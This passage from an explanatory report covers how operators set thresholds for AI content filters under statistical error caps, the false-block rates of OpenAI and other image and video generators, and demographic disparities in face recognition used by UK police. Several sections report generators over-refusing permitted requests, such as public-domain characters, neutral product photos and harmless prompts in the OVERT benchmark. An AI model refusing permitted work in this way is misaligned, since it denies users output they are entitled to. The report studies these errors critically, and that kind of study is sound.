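4. Choose the most permissive candidate whose bound is within the cap. For a cap on misses, this is the highest threshold that passes. For a cap on false blocks, it is the lowest, which catches the most prohibited images.

The third step can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which so few errors would still be plausible. With no errors and 95% confidence, it reduces to the rule of three. With five candidate thresholds, the operator can calculate each bound at 99% confidence, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

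The table shows invented results for 2,000 permitted images and a 1% cap on false blocks.

| Threshold | False blocks | Measured rate | Upper bound | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 0.23% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.50% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.40% | 0.87% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.70% | 1.27% | No |
| 0.5 | 31 | 1.55% | 2.32% | No |

The operator should choose 0.7. The measured rate at 0.6 is also below 1%, but 2,000 images are too few to rule out a true rate above the cap.

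*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this procedure on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The system could accept or reject each answer, and the cap was 5% errors among accepted answers. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on the classifier's uncertainty accepted answers for 85% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The share accepted fell to 81% with 500 calibration images and 71% with 250.

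Two weaker scores could not meet the 5% cap at all with 250 images. The experiment covered 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, so each bound had to hold at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/315. Even a threshold that made no errors would then have to accept at least 171 of the 250 images to pass. A score that gives low uncertainty to a few wrong answers can't accept that many without an error.

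Dividing the 5% among 200 candidates raises the upper limit after a clean test from 3/n to about 8.3/n. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead tests candidates in a fixed sequence. An operator applying this to false blocks would start with the strictest threshold and test each candidate at the full 95% confidence. The operator must fix the order in advance and stop at the first failure.

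### Guarantees on the average

*Conformal risk control* gives a weaker guarantee and needs less data. *CARE* (2026), a paper on checking medical summaries, sets out the rule. Each calibration example has a loss between 0 and 1, and for false blocks the loss is 1 if the filter blocks a permitted image and 0 if it doesn't. The operator accepts a threshold if

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the cap. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next image as if it were an error.

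With 2,000 permitted images and a 1% cap, conformal risk control allows 19 false blocks, so the operator could lower the threshold to 0.6, where there were 14. The Clopper–Pearson procedure keeps the true rate within the cap for at least 95% of the calibration sets an operator might draw. Conformal risk control keeps only the average rate over all such sets within the cap, so any one operator's rate may exceed it. An operator with a contractual commitment on false blocks should therefore prefer the Clopper–Pearson procedure.

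The rule also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this allows the search to stop at the first setting that passes. The rate of false blocks meets this requirement because lowering the threshold can only add false blocks. Precision can rise or fall, so an operator that wants to guarantee it can use the four-step procedure instead, counting errors among blocked images.

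The operator should also calculate the miss rate on prohibited images only. Dividing by all images would be a serious mistake when violations are rare. If 0.5% of images are prohibited, a filter that blocks nothing stays within a budget of 1% of all images. *CORA* (2026) has a similar problem with its denominator. It uses conformal risk control to choose the most permissive threshold that keeps harmful actions by AI phone-app agents within a budget. It describes a 1% budget as allowing no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful, but its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system stops. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

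### When future images are different

All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the calibration data. Conformal risk control requires the calibration examples and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson procedure requires independent draws from the same population. A calibration set of prompts written to provoke violations fails both conditions, as does last month's traffic if a new group of users has arrived or the company has updated its generator since then.

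*ShiftGuard* uses clean images from one public collection and one trained network, so despite its name it does not test what happens when the data change. Gogulapati warns that the guarantees apply only to images from the same source. They also apply only to the stream as a whole, so a filter can meet a 1% cap overall while wrongly blocking far more than 1% of pictures of a particular group of people.

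Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, show how far a threshold can miss its target on new material, though they used no formal guarantee. They trained a small safety classifier on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They then set a confidence threshold for the classifier to decide at least 80% of cases automatically and refer the rest. The share decided automatically, called *coverage*, differs from recall because it counts both safe and unsafe decisions.

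| New benchmark | Coverage without calibration training | Coverage with calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent actions) | 34% | 73% |
| PolicyGuardBench (new policies) | 42% | 78% |
| DynaBench (new policies) | 41% | 76% |

Without calibration training, the same threshold would have sent more than half of the new cases to reviewers. The training penalised the model when its confidence didn't match its results across different forms of the same case, with a larger penalty for overconfidence. It brought coverage to just below the target on all three benchmarks. The F1 score on accepted cases was higher without this training because the classifier accepted only the easier ones. An operator that checked only the quality of the automatic decisions would therefore have missed the low coverage.

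### Scores with nothing in between

An operator can only choose among thresholds that separate some scores from others. If 2% of permitted images get the maximum score of 1, a threshold can meet a 1% cap on false blocks only by blocking nothing, which releases every prohibited image. A larger calibration set does not remove this limit.

Reasoning classifiers come close to this. Na tested one whose scores were almost all at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. Na's result covers one reasoning classifier on one family of benchmarks, but Chegini and colleagues found similar failures. On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe responses, their reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses at the default threshold and flagged 17.9% of the safe ones. Its recall fell to zero when false positives were limited to 1%.

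Averaging several runs can produce finer scores, as it did for GPT-4o in the email test by Bista and colleagues. Averaging would probably help Na's reasoning classifier much less. When Na had the classifier write out its reasoning again for the same input, only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed, so most averages would still be zero or one.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem either. Chegini and colleagues tried this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With its reasoning switched off, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% using the stated numbers and 30.6% using the probabilities the model assigned to the words "safe" and "unsafe". The two scores ranked examples similarly overall, but the stated numbers took too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold.

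Two changes did help. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised the reasoning version's recall on one benchmark from 21.5% to 40.1%. Averaging the scores from the reasoning and direct versions helped detect answers that their source documents do not support. On questions about Covid research, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% for the direct version, 70.6% for the reasoning version and 79.2% for the average. Chegini and colleagues did not report a test of averaging for safety classification, so an operator would have to check whether it helps there.

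### Guarantees built on disputed labels

A guarantee limits how often the filter disagrees with the labels in the calibration set, and some of those labels are mistakes. Mansfield and Wayman warn that errors in collecting test data can easily exceed the errors of the device being tested. If someone accidentally labels a clear likeness "permitted" and the filter blocks it, that correct block is counted as a false one. In the table above, four such mistakes would account for half the false blocks at 0.7.

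More careful labeling can correct mistakes, but it can't resolve disagreement about borderline cases. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had two language models label the actions of AI agents, and settled the models' disagreements themselves. They also checked the whole test set and report 92% human agreement on its labels. If people dispute about 8% of the labels, whether a classifier keeps its error rate to 1% or less depends heavily on whose labels the operator uses.

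Suppose the calibration set behind the table also contains 20 borderline images that score above 0.7, all labelled "prohibited". A second panel decides the resemblance is too slight and relabels them "permitted". The false blocks at 0.7 rise from 8 in 2,000 to 28 in 2,020, and the upper bound rises from 0.87% to about 2.1%, so the threshold no longer meets the 1% cap.

A larger calibration set wouldn't settle whether the filter meets the cap. With 100 times as many images in the same proportions, the first panel's bound would be about 0.43% and the second's about 1.45%. That would remove nearly all the statistical uncertainty, but the panels would still disagree.

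An operator can require a threshold to pass under every labelling it considers reasonable. A cap on false blocks is hardest to meet when all the borderline images count as permitted, and a cap on misses is hardest to meet when they all count as prohibited. If no threshold passes both tests, the operator has to decide which images its rule covers before it can promise anything about them.

Conformal risk control is another option because it accepts losses between 0 and 1. If 55% of reviewers see a likeness in the senator's picture, blocking it can count as a loss of 0.45. The operator then averages over all images, since none is wholly permitted or prohibited. The guarantee limits the average share of reviewers who would object to a block. Clopper–Pearson bounds don't work with fractional losses, so an operator that wants the stronger guarantee needs a different bound.

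If the operator leaves the borderline images out of the calibration set, the guarantee covers only clear cases.

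## How much legitimate output image filters block

Operators have few published false-block rates from other companies to compare with their own. OpenAI has released some for its image and video generators, and they vary widely with the test prompts.

### Both error rates for 4o image generation

When OpenAI added 4o image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, it published two rates. The *safe rate* is the share of tests in which the system didn't produce a violating image. The *not over-refusing* rate is the share in which it didn't refuse a request that the policy allowed. OpenAI measured both with only the prompt and output filters on, and again with the chat model also able to refuse.

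| Test prompts | Safe rate: filters only | Safe rate: with chat refusals | Not over-refusing: filters only | Not over-refusing: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human red-teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Written by a model | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On prompts from red-teamers, who try to make a system break its rules, adding chat refusals cut unsafe results from 45 to 29 per 1,000 and raised wrongful refusals from 59 to 144 per 1,000. OpenAI doesn't give the denominators. If the first rate is per 1,000 prohibited requests and the second is per 1,000 permitted ones, and both kinds of request are equally common, adding chat refusals was worthwhile only if an unsafe result was more than five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only 1% of requests were prohibited, an unsafe result would have to be more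 than 500 times as bad.

On realistic prompts, each rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points, which brings that last figure down to about 100. The filters alone wrongly refused 0.4% of permitted requests in this test, compared with 5.9% for the human red-teamers' prompts and 10.1% for the model-written ones. This is probably because permitted red-team prompts are still close to the boundary, while most people's requests aren't. The realistic set was text only, so it doesn't cover edits to uploaded photographs.

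People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If its filters still blocked 0.4% of permitted requests, they would stop about 16 million a week. This gives only a sense of scale, because the system has changed a good deal since 2025.

Chat refusals increased over-refusal most for requests about violence, abuse and hate. On 1,266 human-written examples, they raised the safe rate from 0.914 to 0.952 but cut the rate of not over-refusing from 0.917 to 0.795. For erotic content, the rate of not over-refusing fell only from 0.912 to 0.884. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in fiction and art, and hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures, so the right decision often depended on context. OpenAI called it challenging to separate bullying from self-deprecating humour.

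### A classifier tuned towards "child"

The same document gives figures for the classifier described earlier, which sorts pictures into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and neither. That classifier checks uploads rather than outputs, but its figures show the effect of a company deliberately assigning borderline cases to one side.

The test set had 1,113 images of photorealistic children. Recall was 0.97, so the classifier labelled about 1,080 of them correctly. Precision was 0.80, so those 1,080 were 80% of everything it labelled "child":

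1,080 / 0.80 = 1,350

1,350 − 1,080 = 270

It therefore gave the label "child" to about 270 images that didn't show a photorealistic child, and missed about 33 that did.

Most of the 270 images were of adults. The classifier misclassified 22.4% of the 919 photorealistic adults, or about 206. It recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it must have labelled nearly all of those 206 as "child". The other 64 or more were images such as cartoons.

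At launch, OpenAI didn't let anyone edit an uploaded photorealistic picture of a child, so an adult with a young face might have been unable to edit her own photograph. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploaded photographs of people show children. The classifier would correctly label 97 of these. If it mislabelled a fifth of the 900 adults, it would label 180 adults as children, and nearly two in three "child" labels would be wrong. The real share would be lower if most of the adults in OpenAI's test looked unusually young.

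Falsely labeling an adult as a child blocks only one edit, while missing a child lets a stranger alter a photograph of a real child, possibly into sexual material. But the harm attributed to a miss should be only what remains after the other safeguards have acted. OpenAI also compared uploads with known abuse material and had another classifier to block sexual content involving minors, so many of the missed photographs would still have been protected from the worst edits. We also can't infer how OpenAI weighed the two errors from the eight false labels for every missed child without knowing how many more children it would have missed at the next higher threshold.

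OpenAI built this classifier from an earlier one, and the *Sora System Card* (2024) gives full counts for that earlier version. It caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, a recall of 97.9%, with a precision of 81%. The 4o version had almost the same recall and precision, but its false labels fell on different kinds of images. Of the 366 images the earlier classifier wrongly flagged, 323 showed fictitious children, such as cartoons, which the policy allowed. Only 36 showed realistic adults, or 2.6% of the adults in the test. The test sets differed, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, an operator couldn't tell from precision and recall alone whether false blocks affect animators or young-looking adults.

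### False blocks at Sora 2's output filter

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) comes closest to measuring an output classifier on its own. OpenAI ran red-team prompts through a version of the video model that didn't refuse, then ran its production filters on the resulting videos' frames, captions and audio transcripts. The false-block rates below are 100% minus the published rate of not over-refusing.

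| Category | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Self-harm has both the highest recall and the highest false-block rate, which suggests a stricter threshold for that category. For sexual content, the filters had lower rates of both misses and false blocks when the video used a real person's likeness, which a stricter threshold can't produce. Either those cases were easier to judge or OpenAI had better classifiers for them.

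If only 100 of 10,000 videos were prohibited political persuasion, the filter would catch about 96 of them and wrongly block about 132 permitted videos. Ordinary permitted videos are probably less provocative than the permitted ones in this test, so the real number of false blocks should be lower.

OpenAI published no error rates for Sora 2's rule against showing real people without their consent, the rule that most resembles a ban on likenesses.

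### What a second filter adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reported recall separately for two layers of filtering, one that examines the prompt and one that examines images. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, had an automated grader judge each image ten times, and counted an image as violating if the consensus of those judgements was that it broke the rules.

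| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two layers often catch the same images, so their recalls can't be added together. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 529 violations, 469 of which the image layer also caught. The other 60 raised recall by 8.8 points. If the layers' errors were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same violations. They missed 27, which suggests that some violations are hard for both layers.

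False blocks accumulate in the same way. If each of two filters can block a request by itself, and they wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of permitted requests, then

combined false-block rate = f₁ + f₂ − (share wrongly blocked by both)

If two filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, together they wrongly block between 1%, if they always err on the same requests, and 2%, if they never do. Five independent filters at 1% each would wrongly block 4.9%. Prompt and image filters probably overlap less in their false blocks than in their correct ones. A prompt filter can block a request for a harmless picture because of an alarming word, and an image filter can block the result of an innocent prompt because it happens to resemble prohibited content.

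An operator should therefore judge a new layer by what it adds to the existing layers. If 1% of requests are prohibited and the prompt layer would wrongly block another 0.5% of permitted requests, then in 10,000 requests it would add about 9 catches and 50 false blocks, or 5 to 6 false blocks for each extra catch. Someone who tested the prompt layer alone would see it catch 77 of the 100 prohibited requests and think the tradeoff was far better.

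If the extra catches come with too many blocked legitimate images, the operator could instead lower the image layer's threshold or combine the evidence from both layers into one score. With a combined score, a suspicious prompt makes a borderline image more likely to be blocked, but a clearly harmless image can still pass despite a badly worded prompt, which can't happen when either layer can block an image on its own. OpenAI took a step in this direction with Images 2.5 in September 2026, analysing uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits.

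### The rate missing from the newer cards

OpenAI gives no false-block rate for Images 2.0. In its test, the grader found no violation in 2,427 of the 3,112 standard-mode images. OpenAI could have calculated a false-block rate for difficult prompts by counting how many of those 2,427 images the two layers flagged.

The main result was 99.1% "safe output", which counts every image the grader found harmless, even if a filter would have blocked it. A system that blocked everything would score 100%. Thinking mode reached 99.2% despite its lower recall because it turned many prohibited requests into safe pictures, leaving fewer violations for the filters to catch.

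The recall figures also depend on the grader. Taking ten judgements from the same model reduces random variation, but all ten depend on how that model interprets the policy, so they are much less informative than ten independent opinions. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the ten had to agree to form a consensus. If nearly all of them did, the 685 violations would be mostly clear cases, and recall on borderline ones could be much lower than 87.3%.

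For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the results of its adversarial prompts into three groups:

| Model | Safe image shown | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. For Images 2.0, the share of images that were violations missed by both layers was nearly double the 0.87% in its own card, which used a different test. Some categories were also very small, and the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. With a set that size, the rule of three means Sunburst's true failure rate on extremism could be nearly 8% despite its perfect result.

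There is no false-block rate for Images 2.5 either. OpenAI labels the middle group "unsafe generation blocked" and marks it "higher is better", but defines it as every case in which the system blocked the prompt and showed no image. Blocking a request that would have produced a harmless picture therefore counts as a success.

Developers who build their own filters have even less information. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that scores text and images, but reports accuracy only for text. The model scores images for self-harm, sexual content and violence, and has no category for likeness.

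### Testing generators on harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an academic benchmark, measures false refusals more directly, using 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. The prompts cover nine categories, such as privacy, copyright and violence. One asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*.

The researchers started mainly from harmless questions that text models tend to refuse. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite these as requests for pictures, then remove any that had become harmful. When people checked 100 prompts in each category, more than 92% of those Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers then gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. They also made a harmful counterpart for each prompt in a sample of 1,800, and kept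 1,785 after checking.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts about individuals' privacy refused | Harmful prompts about individuals' privacy refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 36.0% | 58.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 7.5% | 55.0% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
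| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers chose prompts that were likely to provoke refusals, so the figures don't measure the share of ordinary requests that a system blocks. All five systems are also old by now. The comparisons between systems are more informative than the rates themselves.

DALL·E 3 appears twice, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT version had the same filters with stricter settings. If so, the two rows are two operating points of one system. The ChatGPT version stopped 19 more of every 100 harmful requests but also refused 33 more of every 100 harmless ones. If 1% of requests were harmful and these rates held, a miss would have to be about 170 times as bad as a false block to justify the stricter settings.

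Across systems and groups of categories, safer handling of harmful prompts tended to come with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The researchers overstate this trade-off between safety and usefulness when they call it fundamental, because the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones. Better filtering could therefore have prevented some of Imagen 3's false refusals.

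On prompts about illegal activities, two systems did worse than chance. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones. One of them rejected a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a prompt showing smugglers charting such routes in a warehouse. Changing the threshold would not fix a filter that scores the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on a filter that examines finished images, also refused harmless prompts about individuals' privacy more often than harmful ones.

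Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini reword the harmless prompts. For illegal activities, DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A user who asks for a satirical drawing and gets a bland one loses about as much as a user who gets nothing, but only the second case counts as a refusal. Systems that turn risky requests into safe ones without telling the user, as Images 2.0 does in thinking mode, could have the same problem. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses the OVERT prompts to test editing unsafe images after generation instead of withholding them.

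### Dracula in Paris

In the days after Sora 2's launch, users filled it with well-known characters, including SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform, and rights holders apparently complained. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that the app was refusing all sorts of requests, including some for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are in the public domain. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app displayed a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

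These reports don't give a false-block rate, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered a threshold, widened a blocklist or did both. But they illustrate that, for both copyright and likeness filters, a similarity score can't show whether a resemblance is allowed. Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, published in 1897, is in the public domain, so copyright is no reason to block even a perfect likeness of his count.

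An operator could exempt such characters by name, just as it could exempt people who have consented. This works for Dracula but not for every character. The bear in A. A. Milne's first Winnie-the-Pooh book is free to use in the United States, but some of Disney's later versions are still under copyright. A generated bear may resemble both, so the operator would still have to decide how much resemblance to Disney's versions to allow.

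### Satire, news and everyday work

OVERT has no category for satire or news, and the evidence on both is mostly indirect. In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI groups religious satire with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people as content its system should guard against, and the system blocked 23.9% of prompts in that group. Under OpenAI's rule, blocking a satirical picture of a religious figure is correct, so a false-block rate wouldn't include it even if OpenAI published one, although the block still prevents a cartoonist from making the picture.

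Sora's first filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 88.8% on about 500 synthetic prompts. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them were violations. If half were, the filter wrongly flagged about 31 of the 250 permitted prompts, or 12%. OpenAI acknowledged that news and documentary pictures are difficult because a protest scene can be legitimate creative work or, if presented as a current event, disinformation. An output filter receives the same scene in both cases.

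Several studies have found that refusals correlate with political subjects and vocabulary. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that prompts about politics in countries such as China and Russia were blocked much more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists using DALL·E 3, found that "police", "cop", the anti-police slogan "ACAB", "body" and "fingers" were more common in rejected prompts. "Officer" and "safe" were more common in accepted prompts, and "safe" had the strongest association with acceptance of any word. These are correlations in one group's prompts, and the study warns against treating them as a full audit, but they are consistent with a filter that reacts more to words than to the picture a user wants.

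*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested OpenAI's and Google's models on requests to alter photographs, sending each request five times. Requests containing "gay" were refused more often than those containing "straight". Google's Gemini refused less often overall, and OpenAI's model was more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and fulfill it on another.

Filters also block people doing ordinary work. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complains that Google's image generator keeps rejecting neutral product pictures, including pictures of everyday clothing. One complaint can't establish a rate, but it shows how false blocks can harm a business that has come to rely on a generator instead of photo shoots.

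*ICAT* (2026) tests how well video models predict physical dangers and needed 7,272 videos from each system. Google's Veo 3.1 refused 2.1% of requests, and OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 42.0%. Sora 2's figure includes repeated attempts, so a smaller number of repeatedly refused prompts could account for many of the refusals. The researchers reworded the prompts in neutral language for 214 of the 909 test cases. Some of the requested videos may have broken OpenAI's rules on violence, so these refusals weren't necessarily errors under its policy, even though the purpose was safety research.

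A system that blocks heavily may still let harmful requests through. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. *FVH-Bench* (2026) asked the same model and ten others for pictures that aren't overtly shocking but would help someone do harm. GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate of the eleven, at 5.38%.

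## Unequal error rates across demographic groups

An overall false-block rate can hide large differences between groups. In the police test described earlier, the same software was used for everyone, with a threshold of 0.85. It returned the wrong person in 0.2% of searches overall, but in 1.2% of searches with photographs of Black women and in none of those with photographs of White men.

### Why one threshold gives different errors

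The hypothetical matcher from the earlier example gives pairs of different people an average score of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Suppose those figures hold for one group, but the average for a second group is 0.10, with the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 0.40, the matcher falsely matches 1 in 165,000 pairs from the first group and about 1 in 11,000 from the second. The first group would have the same false match rate as the second if its threshold were lowered to 0.35.

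If the second group's same-person scores have also risen by 0.05, the matcher misses 0.6% of true pairs in that group instead of 2.3%, so its members get more false matches but fewer misses. If those scores haven't changed, its members still get more false matches, and the miss rate stays at 2.3%.

NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics* attributes demographic differences in face recognition false positives to shifts in groups' scores. These differences occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few pictures of the group. False negatives depend more on photography. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

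### The police test by group

The National Physical Laboratory reported the Cognitec software's rates of wrong matches (FPIR) and correct matches (TPIR) by sex and ethnicity.

| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.90 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
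| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person almost equally often in every group, but its false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is misleading because it combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men. The FPIR was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

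Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the disparity then appeared in misses, with the software missing 17.0% of Black men and 1.0% of Asian men. The most affected group also changed, from Black women, who had the most false positives at 0.80, to Black men, who had the most misses at 0.90.

Displacement explains some of this. Asian men had many false positives and few misses, while Black men had few false positives and many misses, as if the software scored all pairs of Asian men a little higher. Displacement doesn't explain the results for Black women, who had more false positives than White women at 0.80 and slightly more misses at 0.90. The software was probably worse at telling Black women apart from one another.

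Some of these rates come from very few people. The standard error for White people at 0.80 is 0.04%, as large as the rate itself, which we would expect if a single volunteer produced all the false positives. The test included 60 Black women, and a rough 95% interval for their FPIR is 5% to 15%. The difference between Black and White women is therefore clear, but the ratio of 99 to 1 is unreliable.

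At 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. Its criteria treat a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or of no consequence to the people affected. The significance criterion is awkward because a smaller test would find fewer significant differences, so more systems would pass. An FPIR of 1.2% would mean 12,000 false blocks per million permitted images, and a test on 60 people can't show that a difference of that size is due to chance.

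### Other algorithms

The Cognitec results fit a wider pattern. In December 2019, NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one comparisons, many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such difference between Asian and White faces, which suggests that training data matters. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that large differences remained in NIST's September 2026 results.

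NIST published a second report in 2022 on how to summarise differences in error rates between demographic groups, and NIST's current table gives several measures for each algorithm. To calculate these measures, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000 and divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It compares only people from the same group, which is a harder test than comparing random strangers.

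The size of the disparity depends heavily on how it is measured. One measure divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's, and another divides it by the average. For the six groups in the Cognitec test at 0.80, the first gives infinity, because White men had no false positives, and the second gives 3.2. An operator comparing two matchers should look at the underlying rates as well as the ratio.

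The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) applied the police test to another company's software, which allows a direct comparison. At a threshold where Idemia's overall FPIR was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, a ratio of about 3.5. Cognitec's ratio was 99 at a similar overall rate of 2.7%. Differences between groups in Idemia's false positives were not statistically significant at that threshold.

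At a very strict threshold that missed 5% of true matches overall, Idemia's matcher missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, whereas Cognitec's, at a threshold of 0.90, missed more Black men than Black women. An operator therefore can't assume that its own matcher performs worst on the same group as another matcher.

### How British police raised a threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, learned of the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament by one of its ministers (Sarah Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned in September that the system was biased, according to an investigation based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which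 greatly reduced the bias.

The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. In a statement reported by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. She also pointed to reissued training and guidance.

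The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's report puts the TPIR at the police setting above 99%, which suggests a threshold of around 0.80 or lower. In the laboratory's results, the TPIR exceeds 99% only at those thresholds, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database return a match.

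The 56% and 14% figures both count searches that returned anyone, including the wrong person, so the fall between them doesn't show how many correct leads were lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the FPIR from 32.6% to 0.2% and the TPIR by only 2.4 percentage points. If police searches followed the same pattern, most of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. But many police images come from CCTV or doorbell cameras, and true matches may score much lower with those than with the laboratory's sharp photographs, in which case many of the lost leads could have been correct. To find out, the police would have to check how many were correct, and no such count seems to be public.

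Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, so the higher threshold would now remove possible matches from about 10,500 of them. The forces felt that loss directly, but most of the people in the database who would no longer come up as possible suspects would never have known they had benefited. Similarly, a filter's operator hears from both the people whose pictures the filter blocks and those whose likenesses it misses, but not equally often.

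The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and found this "disappointing".

The Home Office planned to replace Cognitec's software with Idemia's, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. That seems not to have happened, since the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the new algorithm as due to be available for forces to roll out "from next year". Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)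 summarised press coverage of an official inspection. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators acted on matches without enough further checks.

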